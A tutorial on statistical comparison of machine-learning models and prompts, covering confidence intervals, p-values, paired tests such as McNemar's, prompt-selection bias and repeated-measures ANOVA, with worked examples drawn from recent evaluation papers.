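# Comparing machine-learning models with ANOVA, effect sizes and multiple-comparison corrections

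## What does it mean to say that one model scored better than another?

Researchers compare machine-learning models by running them on the same test and comparing their scores. A test consists of items, which are single questions or test cases that the researcher scores separately for each model, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. A model that scores 82% on one set of items might score 79% on another set of the same kind, so a small gap between two models can come from which items happened to be on the test. Statisticians faced the same problem earlier with crop varieties and drugs, and their methods also apply to machine-learning models. Significance tests assess a single gap, analysis of variance (ANOVA) compares several models at once, effect sizes measure how large a gap is, and corrections adjust for making many comparisons together.

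Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced language-model benchmarks, and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results. Statistical tests can change how we interpret a ranking. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, used published scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark of 14,042 questions, to compare every pair of nine models. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8 points between the top two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Chandrahas had only the overall accuracies, and comparing the models' answers question by question might have shown significant differences between some of those pairs.

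### A score of 80% on 500 items

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly. How far might 80% be from its true accuracy? That depends on what "true accuracy" means, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual answer: treat the 500 items as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The true accuracy is then the share of that whole population that the model would get right. (This is generous to most tests. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed drew even some of their items at random.)

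Score each item 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write p for the true accuracy. An item's score lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the standard deviation that the score would show over many tests of the same length:

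SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018

The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, using the observed 80% as an estimate of the unknown p. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, halving it requires four times as many items.

With enough items, the score follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 1.96 × 1.8 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. The 95% means that if many researchers each drew 500 items and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. Any one interval either contains it or doesn't. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists 25 common misreadings, including the belief that a particular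 interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

The simple formula is inaccurate on short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that at 100 items the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Worse, if a model gets 20 out of 20, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which implies that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that gives 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. For 400 out of 500, the Wilson interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, so the choice of formula hardly matters on a test of that length.

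Dependence between items is a bigger problem, because adding more items doesn't remove it. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the shared passages, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula.

### From a gap to a p-value

Now let a second model answer 410 of the 500 items, or 82%. Its standard error is 1.7 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), about 2.5 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −2.9 to +6.9 points. (A paired test, which works on the item-by-item differences, usually gives a narrower one.)

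The null hypothesis is that the two models are equally accurate over the whole population of items. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Here the 2-point gap is 0.81 standard errors from zero, and 42% of a normal distribution lies at least that far from its mean, counting both directions, so p = 0.42. A gap this large is unsurprising, since two equally accurate models would differ by 2 points or more in 42% of such tests.

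A result is statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. Greenland and colleagues stress that the researcher should fix the threshold when designing the study, whereas the p-value is computed from the data. A test and its matching 95% interval use the same calculation, so p is below 0.05 exactly when the interval for the gap between the models' scores excludes zero.

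That rule applies to the interval for the *gap*. The error bars on two models' scores can overlap even when the difference between them is significant. For example, if the models score 80% and 85% on 500 items each, their intervals are 76.5–83.5% and 81.9–88.1%, which overlap, but the test of the gap gives p = 0.037.

A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive (type I error) is a significant result when there is no true difference. The significance threshold sets how often this happens, so a threshold of 0.05 gives false positives in about 5% of comparisons between equally good models. A false negative (type II error) is a non-significant result when there is a true difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size, which equals one minus the false-negative rate for that size.

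A test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, is often low. If the second model really is 2 points better, an unpaired test on 500 items has a power of about 13%. Raising the power to the customary 80% takes about 6,000 items. On HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must be 11 points apart before an unpaired test finds a significant difference. Greenland and colleagues point out that even if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, there is a 32% chance that only one comes out significant, which readers will then take for a contradiction.

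### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis, that the models are equal, so it can't also be the probability that the null hypothesis is true. For the same reason, p = 0.42 does not mean there is a 42% probability that chance alone produced the gap between their scores.

The 5% significance threshold is the chance of getting a significant result when there is no real difference, not the chance that a significant result is wrong. If a team tests 100 prompt edits that have no effect, about five will come out significant, and all of them will be false positives.

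A large p-value doesn't show that two models are equal. The interval from −2.9 to +6.9 contains zero, but it also contains a five-point lead for the second model, which fits the data about as well as no difference does.

A small p-value can come from a false assumption elsewhere in the calculation, such as the assumption that test items are independent. A gap of three standard errors gives p = 0.003. But if the items come in groups, as in DROP, and the correct standard error is three times the one that assumes independence, the same gap is only one standard error and p is 0.32.

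The last confusion is treating a p-value as a measure of how large a difference is. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), a policy statement from the American Statistical Association, presents six principles. The fifth is that a p-value "does not measure the size of an effect or the importance of a result". When the two models above score 80% and 82% on 500 items, p is 0.42. With the same scores on 14,042 items, the length of MMLU, p is about 0.00002, although the gap is still 2 points.

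### What varies at random

The discussion so far has assumed that the sample consists of items, which is often but not always true. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) sorts the statistical questions of machine learning into nine kinds, and *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models* (Williams, 2026) reduces them to three that concern comparisons.

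Williams tells them apart with a distinction from experimental design. A fixed factor has specific values that the researcher wants to know about, such as these two models. A random factor has values that the researcher draws from a large set, hoping to generalize to the rest of it. The sample size is the number of independent draws of the random factor.

**Comparing predictors on one task.** A predictor is a finished model that takes an input and returns an answer. In Dietterich's example, a company sells an instrument with a built-in blood-cell classifier and wants the most accurate classifier, however it was produced. Two versions of a prompt for the same language model are also two predictors. The test items vary at random, and the sample size is the number of independent items, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in the file. Williams compares classifiers that judge, second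 by second, whether a mouse is visible on video. The test set has 20,343 examples, but they come from 176 combinations of a mouse and a short clip, and neighbouring seconds look much alike. Williams therefore averages within each combination, which gives a sample size of 176.

A language model may answer the same item differently on each run. Wang splits the total variance of a score into a part from the choice of items and a part from these changing answers. Averaging several answers to each item reduces only the second part, because the number of items stays the same. In an example from Miller, where item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per item cut the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

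**Comparing learning algorithms on one task.** A learning algorithm takes training data and produces a predictor. Dietterich imagines a mail program that learns to filter junk from the messages each user flags. Every user ends up with a different filter, so the maker has to choose the algorithm that tends to produce good ones. In this comparison, the training data vary at random, and so do choices inside the algorithm, such as a neural network's starting weights. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) found that both change results markedly. If the test set is large enough that its own noise can be ignored, the sample size is the number of independent training runs, so five runs of each algorithm make a sample of five, even with 10,000 test items. Cross-validation yields more runs by reusing overlapping pieces of one dataset,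 but those runs are not independent.

When we compare learning algorithms across tasks, we claim that one does better in general, on datasets nobody has tried yet. We treat the datasets as a random sample, so the sample size is the number of datasets. Williams gives the example of a language model and a graph neural network that must pick the natural sentence from pairs in which a speaker mixes two languages. There are thousands of sentence pairs but only 11 language combinations, so the sample size for a claim about a new combination is 11.

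Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim being made. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52, and each model gives the same answers every time. If only those 100 questions matter, as with a driving-theory test whose questions are public, the second model is better by two questions and no significance test is needed. If the questions are a sample from a larger population, though, each score has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so a lead of 2 is not unusual.

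The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", on exactly the items tested, from "generalized accuracy", on the wider universe of similar items. Its February 2026 announcement, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A similar distinction applies to raters. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, a reliability coefficient rises from .93 to .98 when the panel of three models is treated as fixed, but the higher figure applies only to ratings by those three models.

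### Statistical and practical difference

A statistical difference passes the significance threshold, while a practical difference is large enough to change a decision, such as which model to deploy. No formula determines whether a difference is practical, because that depends on costs and on the consequences of errors. Williams notes that one extra point of accuracy removes a fifth of the remaining errors at 95%, but one in 25 at 75%.

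The p-values from the language-mixing data are a poor guide to the size of the difference between models. For Danish and English, the graph network scored 3.9 points higher on 1,000 sentence pairs (p = 0.045). For Turkish and English, the language model scored 15.7 points higher on only 216 pairs (p = 0.00067). Both differences are significant, but Williams rates the first as barely "small" and the second as "medium" on a standard effect-size measure.

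Suppose a team's current model scores 80%, and switching is worthwhile only for a gain of at least 2 points. The table shows four results the team might get when comparing a new model with the current one using unpaired tests.

| Result | Gap and items | p-value | 95% interval for the gap | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant, large enough to matter | 5 points, 2,000 items | 0.00003 | 2.7 to 7.3 | Switch |
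| Significant, too small to matter | 0.5 points, 100,000 items | 0.005 | 0.15 to 0.85 | Stay: the gain is real but not worth the cost |
| Not significant, large enough to matter | 5 points, 100 items | 0.35 | −5.5 to 15.5 | Test more items before deciding |
| Not significant, too small to matter | 0.2 points, 20,000 items | 0.62 | −0.6 to 1.0 | Stay: even the top of the interval is below 2 points |

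The conclusion in the last row depends on the test having 20,000 items. On 500 items, a gap of 0.2 points is a single extra correct answer, and the interval runs from −4.7 to 5.1. That interval includes both a worthwhile gain and an equally large loss, so the team would be in the same position as in the third row. To claim that two models are practically the same, the team would have to choose an equivalence margin (the largest difference it would treat as negligible) and show that the gap lies inside it.

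## How should a prompt change be tested before and after?

The unpaired tests above treat two scores as if they came from separate sets of items. A team that edits a prompt can usually do better, because it can run the old and the new prompt on the same items and compare the answers one by one. Suppose it does this with 500 questions. The old prompt gets 400 right (80%) and the new one 420 (84%), and the answers match up as follows:

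| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 385 | 15 | 400 |
| Old prompt wrong | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Total | 420 | 80 | 500 |

An unpaired test uses only the totals. Its standard error for the 4-point gain is 2.4 points, so the gain is 1.65 standard errors from zero and p is about 0.10. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 8.8 points. A paired test on the same answers uses the four inner cells. It gives a p-value of about 0.005 and a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.8 points.

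### Why shared items make the test more precise

Some questions are easy under either prompt and others are hard under both, so if each prompt had its own set of questions, one might score higher just because its set was easier. Williams writes each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and leftover noise. Subtracting the two prompts' scores on the same question cancels the question's effect.

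For a randomly drawn item, let A be the new prompt's score and B the old prompt's, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The first two terms are 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.1344 and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. The covariance is the share of items that both prompts get right minus the share expected if their successes were unrelated, which is 385/500 − 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.098. Subtracting twice the covariance gives the variance of the difference, 0.2944 − 0.196 = 0.0984, which is a third of the variance used in the unpaired test. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 points. The team would need about 1,500 questions for each prompt to match that with separate sets of questions.

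The saving from pairing depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated (here 0.67), and there is no saving if they are uncorrelated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 comparisons between open models on four tests and found that pairing cut the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15 (range 1.33 to 5.39). Two wordings of a prompt for one model will often agree more than two different models do, so the saving may well be larger.

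Miller recommends publishing the correlation alongside the two standard errors. A reader without the item-level answers can then calculate the paired standard error, √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

### Three paired tests

The paired t-test works on the list of differences. In the example, the list has 35 entries of +1, 15 of −1 and 450 of 0, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.314. The test statistic is the mean divided by its standard error, 0.04/(0.314/√500) = 2.85, which gives p = 0.005. The same calculation works for graded scores, such as ratings from 0 to 10, if there are enough items for the average difference to be roughly normally distributed.

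McNemar's test is for right-or-wrong scores. It ignores the 450 items on which the prompts agree, since these favour neither prompt, and looks at the 50 discordant items, which exactly one prompt gets right. If the prompts were equally good, each discordant item would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b gains and c losses, the difference b − c would then average zero and have a variance of b + c, so the test statistic is

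(b − c)²/(b + c) = (35 − 15)²/50 = 400/50 = 8

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared standard normal variable. A value of 8 gives p = 0.005. Williams uses a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the absolute difference before squaring because counts are whole numbers. That gives 361/50 = 7.22 and p = 0.007.

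The exact version of McNemar's test uses coin-toss probabilities instead of the approximation. The probability of 15 or fewer heads in 50 fair tosses is 0.0033, and doubling it to cover both directions gives p = 0.007.

The paired bootstrap estimates the confidence interval by resampling instead of using a formula. A program draws 500 items from the original 500 with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both prompts' scores for each item drawn and records the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the 95% confidence interval, and the difference is significant if that interval excludes zero. The method also works for measures that are not averages over items, such as the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall.

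| Test | Scores it suits | Result for the 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired test | Scores from separate sets of items | p = 0.10; −0.8 to 8.8 points |
| Paired t-test | Graded scores, including averages of several runs | p = 0.005; 1.2 to 6.8 points |
| McNemar, chi-squared | Right or wrong, many discordant items | p = 0.005 |
| McNemar, exact | Right or wrong, any number of discordant items | p = 0.007 |
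| Paired bootstrap | Graded scores and measures that are not averages | About 1.2 to 6.8 points |

With 500 right-or-wrong items, the choice among the paired tests matters little. In Kotawala's simulations at that size, all of them had false-positive rates within about one percentage point of the intended 5%. The exact and continuity-corrected versions of McNemar's test were slightly conservative, detecting a difference about 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the other tests.

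The chi-squared and exact versions of the test can disagree in borderline cases. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense sentence completion, two open models differ by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. The chi-squared version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold, so a team should choose which version to use before seeing the results.

### Very small test sets

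Suppose the test has only 20 items, and the new prompt fixes four answers and breaks none. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test gives 16/4 = 4 and p = 0.046, and the paired t-test gives p = 0.04. The bootstrap interval runs from 5 to 40 points. It can't fall below zero, because the data contain no losses to resample. The gain is significant by all three methods, but the exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, the probability that four coin tosses all land the same way.

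In simulated paired comparisons with 3 to 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues also found that intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true difference too rarely on the shorter tests. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two sets of answers.

The exact McNemar test is also valid on a small test set, but it can detect very little. With five discordant items, even five gains and no losses give p = 0.0625. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six discordant items, and if there are exactly six, they must all go in the same direction.

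### Answers that vary between runs

Pairing removes the effect of item difficulty, but not the variation between runs of the same prompt. Suppose each prompt has a 50% chance of answering 40 of the 500 questions correctly. With one run each, about 20 of those questions will be discordant, 10 in each direction. They add 20 to the denominator of McNemar's statistic but, on average, don't change the difference between gains and losses, which is squared in the numerator. Without them, the example would have 25 gains and 5 losses, and the statistic would be 400/30 = 13.3 instead of 8.

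The remedy is to run each prompt several times, average the scores for each item, and apply a paired t-test or bootstrap to the 500 differences. McNemar's test no longer applies, because an average can be a fraction such as 0.6. In Miller's 198-item example, averaging ten answers per item instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a paired test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

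Extra runs should not count as extra items. If a team runs both prompts five times and gets the same answers each time, the repeats add no evidence about which prompt is better. But entering all 2,500 pairs of answers into McNemar's test turns the 35 gains into 175 and the 15 losses into 75, which raises the statistic from 8 to 40 and gives a p-value below one in a billion.

Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to reduce variation between runs, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the test. For example, suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to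 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score.

Answers can also change for reasons unrelated to the edit under test. Many system prompts (standing instructions placed before a user's message) contain a date, and *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examined the effect of changing it. Moving the date forward by one day changes a single token, the unit of text that a model reads. For four of the models, this flipped as many of the 96 items between right and wrong as switching between two dates much further apart. For the Llama models, it flipped about half as many. A team can measure this background variation on its own test by making a meaningless edit and counting the items that flip.

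Pairing doesn't make related questions independent. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, but the gap was concentrated in particular subjects. Treating the subjects as groups multiplied the variance of the paired difference by 31.5. If a prompt change mostly affects one kind of question, the team should calculate the standard error from groups of questions, or resample whole groups in the bootstrap.

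### Choosing the prompt on the test items

The p-value of 0.005 in the example is valid only if the team settled on the new prompt before seeing how it did on these 500 questions. In practice people read the failures, reword the prompt and try again, or write 20 versions and keep the best. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains why this inflates the score even though the model learns nothing from the items. Each prompt's score is its true accuracy plus some luck with this sample, so picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky prompt, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

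When a team picks the best-scoring of several prompts, chance alone can produce a larger gain than the one the team hopes to find. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined GEPA, a program that repeatedly revises a prompt and keeps revisions that score better on a validation set, the items set aside for choosing between versions. On 100 items from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the best of nine candidates gained 1.3 points, while chance alone would produce a median gain of 2.6. On 100 mathematics problems, the best of three candidates gained 6.0 points, and chance would produce a gain of 4.9 or more only one time in 20. That prompt also gained 4.4 points on new problems (p = 0.0019).

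Small validation sets also lead to worse prompt choices. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gave another optimizer, MIPROv2, nearly identical sets of candidate instructions but validation sets of different sizes. On TREC, a question-classification task, the prompt chosen on 16 items gained 5.8 points on fresh items, and its validation score overstated that gain by 5.5 points. The prompt chosen on a larger validation set gained 11.4 points, and its score overstated the gain by 0.7 points. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) proves that the worst-case bias, like the standard error, shrinks with the square root of the number of validation items.

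The cleanest solution is to write and choose prompts on one set of items, then run a single paired test of the winner against the old prompt on another set. A team that tests every candidate needs to correct for the number of tests. When items are scarce, the team can split them repeatedly, choosing the best prompt on one half and scoring it on the other. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) used this method to check whether an optimizer had discarded prompts better than the one it returned. The best discarded prompt seemed 2.1 points better on the full test, but the advantage was −0.1 points over 200 random splits.

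### Testing only the items that failed

One way to test a prompt change is to rerun the cases that went wrong. *Error-Driven Prompt Optimization for Arithmetic Reasoning* (Pándy, Lakatos and Hajdu, 2025) does this with a system that uses Qwen3 4B, a small language model, to write Python code that answers 497 arithmetic questions about tables in financial reports. After each full run, a program groups the wrong answers by type of error. An expert writes a prompt rule to address the largest group, and the model answers that group again with the new rule. The procedure accepts the rule if it fixes at least half of the group and McNemar's exact test gives p ≤ 0.0625. If the rule fails, the expert tries the next-largest group.

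The old prompt failed every item in the group, so no item can get worse. With zero losses, the exact p-value for b fixes is 2 × (1/2)ᵇ, so meeting the threshold of 0.0625 requires at least five fixes.

In the 500-question example, testing only the old prompt's 100 failures would show 35 gains and no losses, with a p-value below one in ten billion. The result would be the same if the new prompt had broken 60 of the other answers instead of 15, which would have lowered the overall score.

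Variation between runs adds a second problem. Items enter the group because they failed once, and some would succeed on a second try with the same prompt. If a group contained eight items that the model had a 50% chance of getting right, rerunning the old prompt would fix five or more of them 36% of the time, so a rule with no effect would pass that often.

Outside the failed group, Pándy and colleagues report only the overall accuracy on the same 497 questions:

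| What the rule covers | Fixed in the failed group | Overall accuracy, before and after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for "percentage change" | 20 of 22 | 59.96% → 64.59% | Accepted |
| "Change in percentage" as a subtraction | 5 of 8 | 64.59% → 67.61% | Accepted |
| Order of subtraction | 3 of 10 | 67.61% → 67.40% | Rejected |
| Meaning of "year average" | 5 of 6 | 67.61% → 70.82% | Accepted |
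| Averages over all relevant years | 4 of 7 | 70.82% → 70.02% | Rejected |
| Exact category names | 2 of 7 | 70.82% → 69.22% | Rejected |

All three rejected rules fixed some failures but lowered overall accuracy, so they must have broken answers elsewhere. The rule about averages over several years fixed four items in its group, but total correct answers fell from 352 to 348. If those four fixes held up in the full run, the other questions had a net loss of eight correct answers. One more fix would have taken the rule past both thresholds.

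The overall improvement, from 298 right answers to 352, is too large to attribute to chance. Pándy and colleagues don't give the discordant counts for the full set, but the totals limit them. Even in the least favourable case, with 199 gains and 145 losses, McNemar's statistic is 54²/344 = 8.5 and p is 0.004. However, the expert wrote the rules after studying errors on these same questions, so without a separate set we can't tell how much of the 11-point gain would carry over to new financial reports.

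### Prompt comparisons from 2026

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, tested how prompts affect a model's response to false information. They gave models questions about recent events, each with a passage that supported a planted false answer, and counted how often the model repeated it. A "Baseline" prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge. A "Verify" prompt told it to check whether the passage was trustworthy and then answer mainly from it. On the same 902 questions, the switch from Baseline to Verify had these effects:

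| Model | Change in false answers (points) | Questions where the model started giving the false answer | Questions where it stopped | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | +13.3 | 123 | 3 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.1 | 9 | 10 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.8 | 15 | 22 | 0.324 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.9 | 10 | 36 | <0.001 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −11.5 | 12 | 116 | <0.001 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −11.5 | 29 | 133 | <0.001 |

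The same edit helped some models and harmed another, so a result for one model says little about the next.

Verify asks for a check and also gives the passage priority, so Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on every model except Claude to separate the two effects. "Passage-first" gives the passage priority without asking for a check. It raised false answers over Baseline in all five models, by between 1.9 and 15.1 points. Verify produced fewer false answers than Passage-first in all five. The difference for o4-mini was only 1.8 points, but 18 questions improved and 2 got worse (p < 0.001). The fourth prompt, "Soft", asks the model to weigh the passage but prefer its own knowledge. It produced fewer false answers than Passage-first in every model, and 28.4 points fewer in o4-mini.

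These comparisons suggest that giving the passage priority causes the damage, although the prompts also differ in other wording. Lai and Huang's main test compared Baseline with Verify for o4-mini on a larger set of 1,802 questions, and they describe the other comparisons as exploratory. In the main test, 251 questions got worse and 5 improved, a net worsening of 13.7 points. Their bootstrap interval is 12.4 to 14.9 points. Readers can check it with the paired formula, which needs the discordant counts that the paper reports and gives a slightly wider interval of 12.0 to 15.3 points.

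Lai and Huang also tested true passages, where a prompt that encourages doubt can lower accuracy. On the larger set, the Verify prompt cut Claude's false answers by 10.7 points, but Claude's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%, mostly because it declined to answer questions it had previously got right.

They did not record the exact model versions and ran some prompts later than others, so changes by the models' providers may have affected the results. The same can happen to any team that compares today's score for a new prompt with last month's score for the old one. Running both prompts in the same session avoids this problem.

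A further experiment can show which part of an edit made the difference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) used language models to label answers as true or hallucinated, and compared the labels with human ones on 900 answers written by three models. The first prompt counted anything absent from a short reference answer as a hallucination, and the second counted only contradictions and false claims. With GPT-5-mini as the labeller, the second prompt was right significantly more often on each model's answers (p < 0.0001 each). On one model's 300 answers, errors fell from 73 to 36. A third, longer prompt made no significant difference.

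The second prompt was also more structured than the first, so Valjakka and colleagues wrote a structured version of the first and a terse version of the second. Adding structure without changing the definition of a hallucination brought no detectable improvement, which suggests that the change in definition caused the difference in results.

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested 27 prompts, covering every combination of three output formats (free-form, JSON or XML), three personas (none, a developer or a senior expert) and three levels of urgency. Five OpenAI models each answered the 164 problems of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter checks, once per prompt. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that in the GPT-4o family, constraints that are harmless alone become harmful when combined.

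Their main significance test, on GPT-4o-mini, compares the best prompt with one constraint (extreme urgency, 82.9%) with the worst prompt with three (JSON, expert persona and moderate urgency, 73.2%). Of the problems that only one of these prompts got right, 22 were solved with the single constraint and 6 with the triple (p = 0.004). But this is the most extreme of 48 possible pairs, since there are 6 prompts with one constraint and 8 with three, and the p-value isn't corrected for that selection. The two prompts also use different levels of urgency, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of adding constraints. In a fairer comparison, going from JSON alone to the same triple lost 18 problems and gained 8 (p = 0.076).

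The other evidence is that all eight triples scored below the prediction from adding up the separate effects of their constraints, by 7.6 points on average. Those eight results are not independent, because every prediction uses the same plain-prompt score as its starting point and as the baseline for each constraint's effect. If that score were 3 points too low, all eight shortfalls would look 6 points too large.

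For a team deciding whether to add all three constraints to a plain prompt, the relevant comparison is between the plain prompt and the prompt with all three added. GPT-4o-mini solved 121 of the 164 problems with the plain prompt and 120 with the worst of the triples whose combined scores Jadhav and colleagues report separately. With most of the other triples in that group, it solved more than with the plain prompt.

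## How does analysis of variance compare several models at once?

A paired test compares two models or prompts, and the number of pairs rises quickly. Four models make six pairs, and the 27 prompts in Jadhav and colleagues' experiment make 351. Every extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally accurate models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 0.05 threshold produced at least one false positive in 19.2% of 2,000 simulations. The rate would be 26.5% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three pairs. A single overall test of whether the four models differ produced a false positive in 5.2% of simulations.

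That overall test was a repeated-measures analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Its null hypothesis is that all the models have the same true average. The calculation compares the spread of the models' averages with the spread that noise alone would cause.

### Three models on four datasets

ANOVA starts from the equation that Williams uses to explain pairing:

score = overall mean + model effect + item effect + residual

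The model effect is how far a model's average lies above or below the overall mean, and the item effect is the same difference for an item. The residual is what remains of a score after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. In the example below, three models each have one score on each of four datasets, so the datasets take the place of items.

| Dataset | A | B | C | Dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
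| 1 | 70 | 72 | 73 | 71.67 |
| 2 | 80 | 83 | 82 | 81.67 |
| 3 | 60 | 61 | 65 | 62.00 |
| 4 | 90 | 92 | 92 | 91.33 |
| Model average | 75 | 77 | 78 | 76.67 |

The model effects are −1.67, 0.33 and 1.33. The dataset effects are −5, 5, −14.67 and 14.67. For model C on the third dataset, the overall mean, model effect and dataset effect add up to 76.67 + 1.33 − 14.67 = 63.33. C scored 65, so the residual is 1.67.

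A sum of squares measures how much variation each part contributes. Square the effect in each of the 12 cells and add up the results:

Models: 4 × (1.67² + 0.33² + 1.33²) = 18.67

Datasets: 3 × (5² + 5² + 14.67² + 14.67²) = 1440.67

Residual: the sum of the 12 squared residuals = 7.33

They sum to 1466.67, the total squared variation around the overall mean. Nearly all of it comes from the datasets, some of which are much harder than others.

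These sums can't be compared directly, because they are calculated from different numbers of independent values. This number is called the sum's degrees of freedom. The three model effects must add up to zero, so two of them determine the third, which leaves 2 degrees of freedom. The four dataset effects have 3 for the same reason. The residuals add up to zero in every row and every column, so the residuals of two models on three datasets determine the other six, which leaves (3 − 1) × (4 − 1) = 6 degrees of freedom.

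Dividing a sum of squares by its degrees of freedom gives a mean square, and F is the ratio of the models' mean square to the residual one:

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 18.67 | 2 | 9.33 | 7.64 |
| Datasets | 1440.67 | 3 | 480.22 | |
| Residual | 7.33 | 6 | 1.22 | |

If the models are equally good, their averages differ only because of the residual noise. Both mean squares then estimate the variance of that noise, and F tends to be near 1. True differences between models make the numerator larger. Statisticians write the result as F(2, 6) = 7.64, with the degrees of freedom of the numerator and the denominator in brackets, because the p-value depends on both. With three models, the p-value is (1 + 2F/d)^(−d/2), where d is the denominator's degrees of freedom. Here that is 3.545⁻³, or about 0.022.

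A one-way ANOVA leaves out the dataset effect, as if each model had been evaluated on its own four datasets. The dataset sum of squares, 1440.67, is then added to the residual, which becomes 1448 on 9 degrees of freedom, a mean square of 160.9. This gives F(2, 9) = 0.06 and p = 0.94. The models differ by the same 1 to 3 points in both analyses, but here the residual includes differences of 30 points between datasets, which makes the gaps between models too small to detect.

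With two models, repeated-measures ANOVA is equivalent to the paired t-test. B beats A by 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.816, so t = 2/(0.816/√4) = 4.90. An ANOVA on the same two columns has a model sum of squares of 8 and a residual sum of squares of 1 on 3 degrees of freedom. F is therefore 8/(1/3) = 24, which is 4.90 squared, and both tests give p = 0.016. F = t² holds in general because, if n differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the model mean square is nd²/2 and the residual mean square is s²/2, and their ratio is nd²/s² = t².

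### Six models on 1,497 questions

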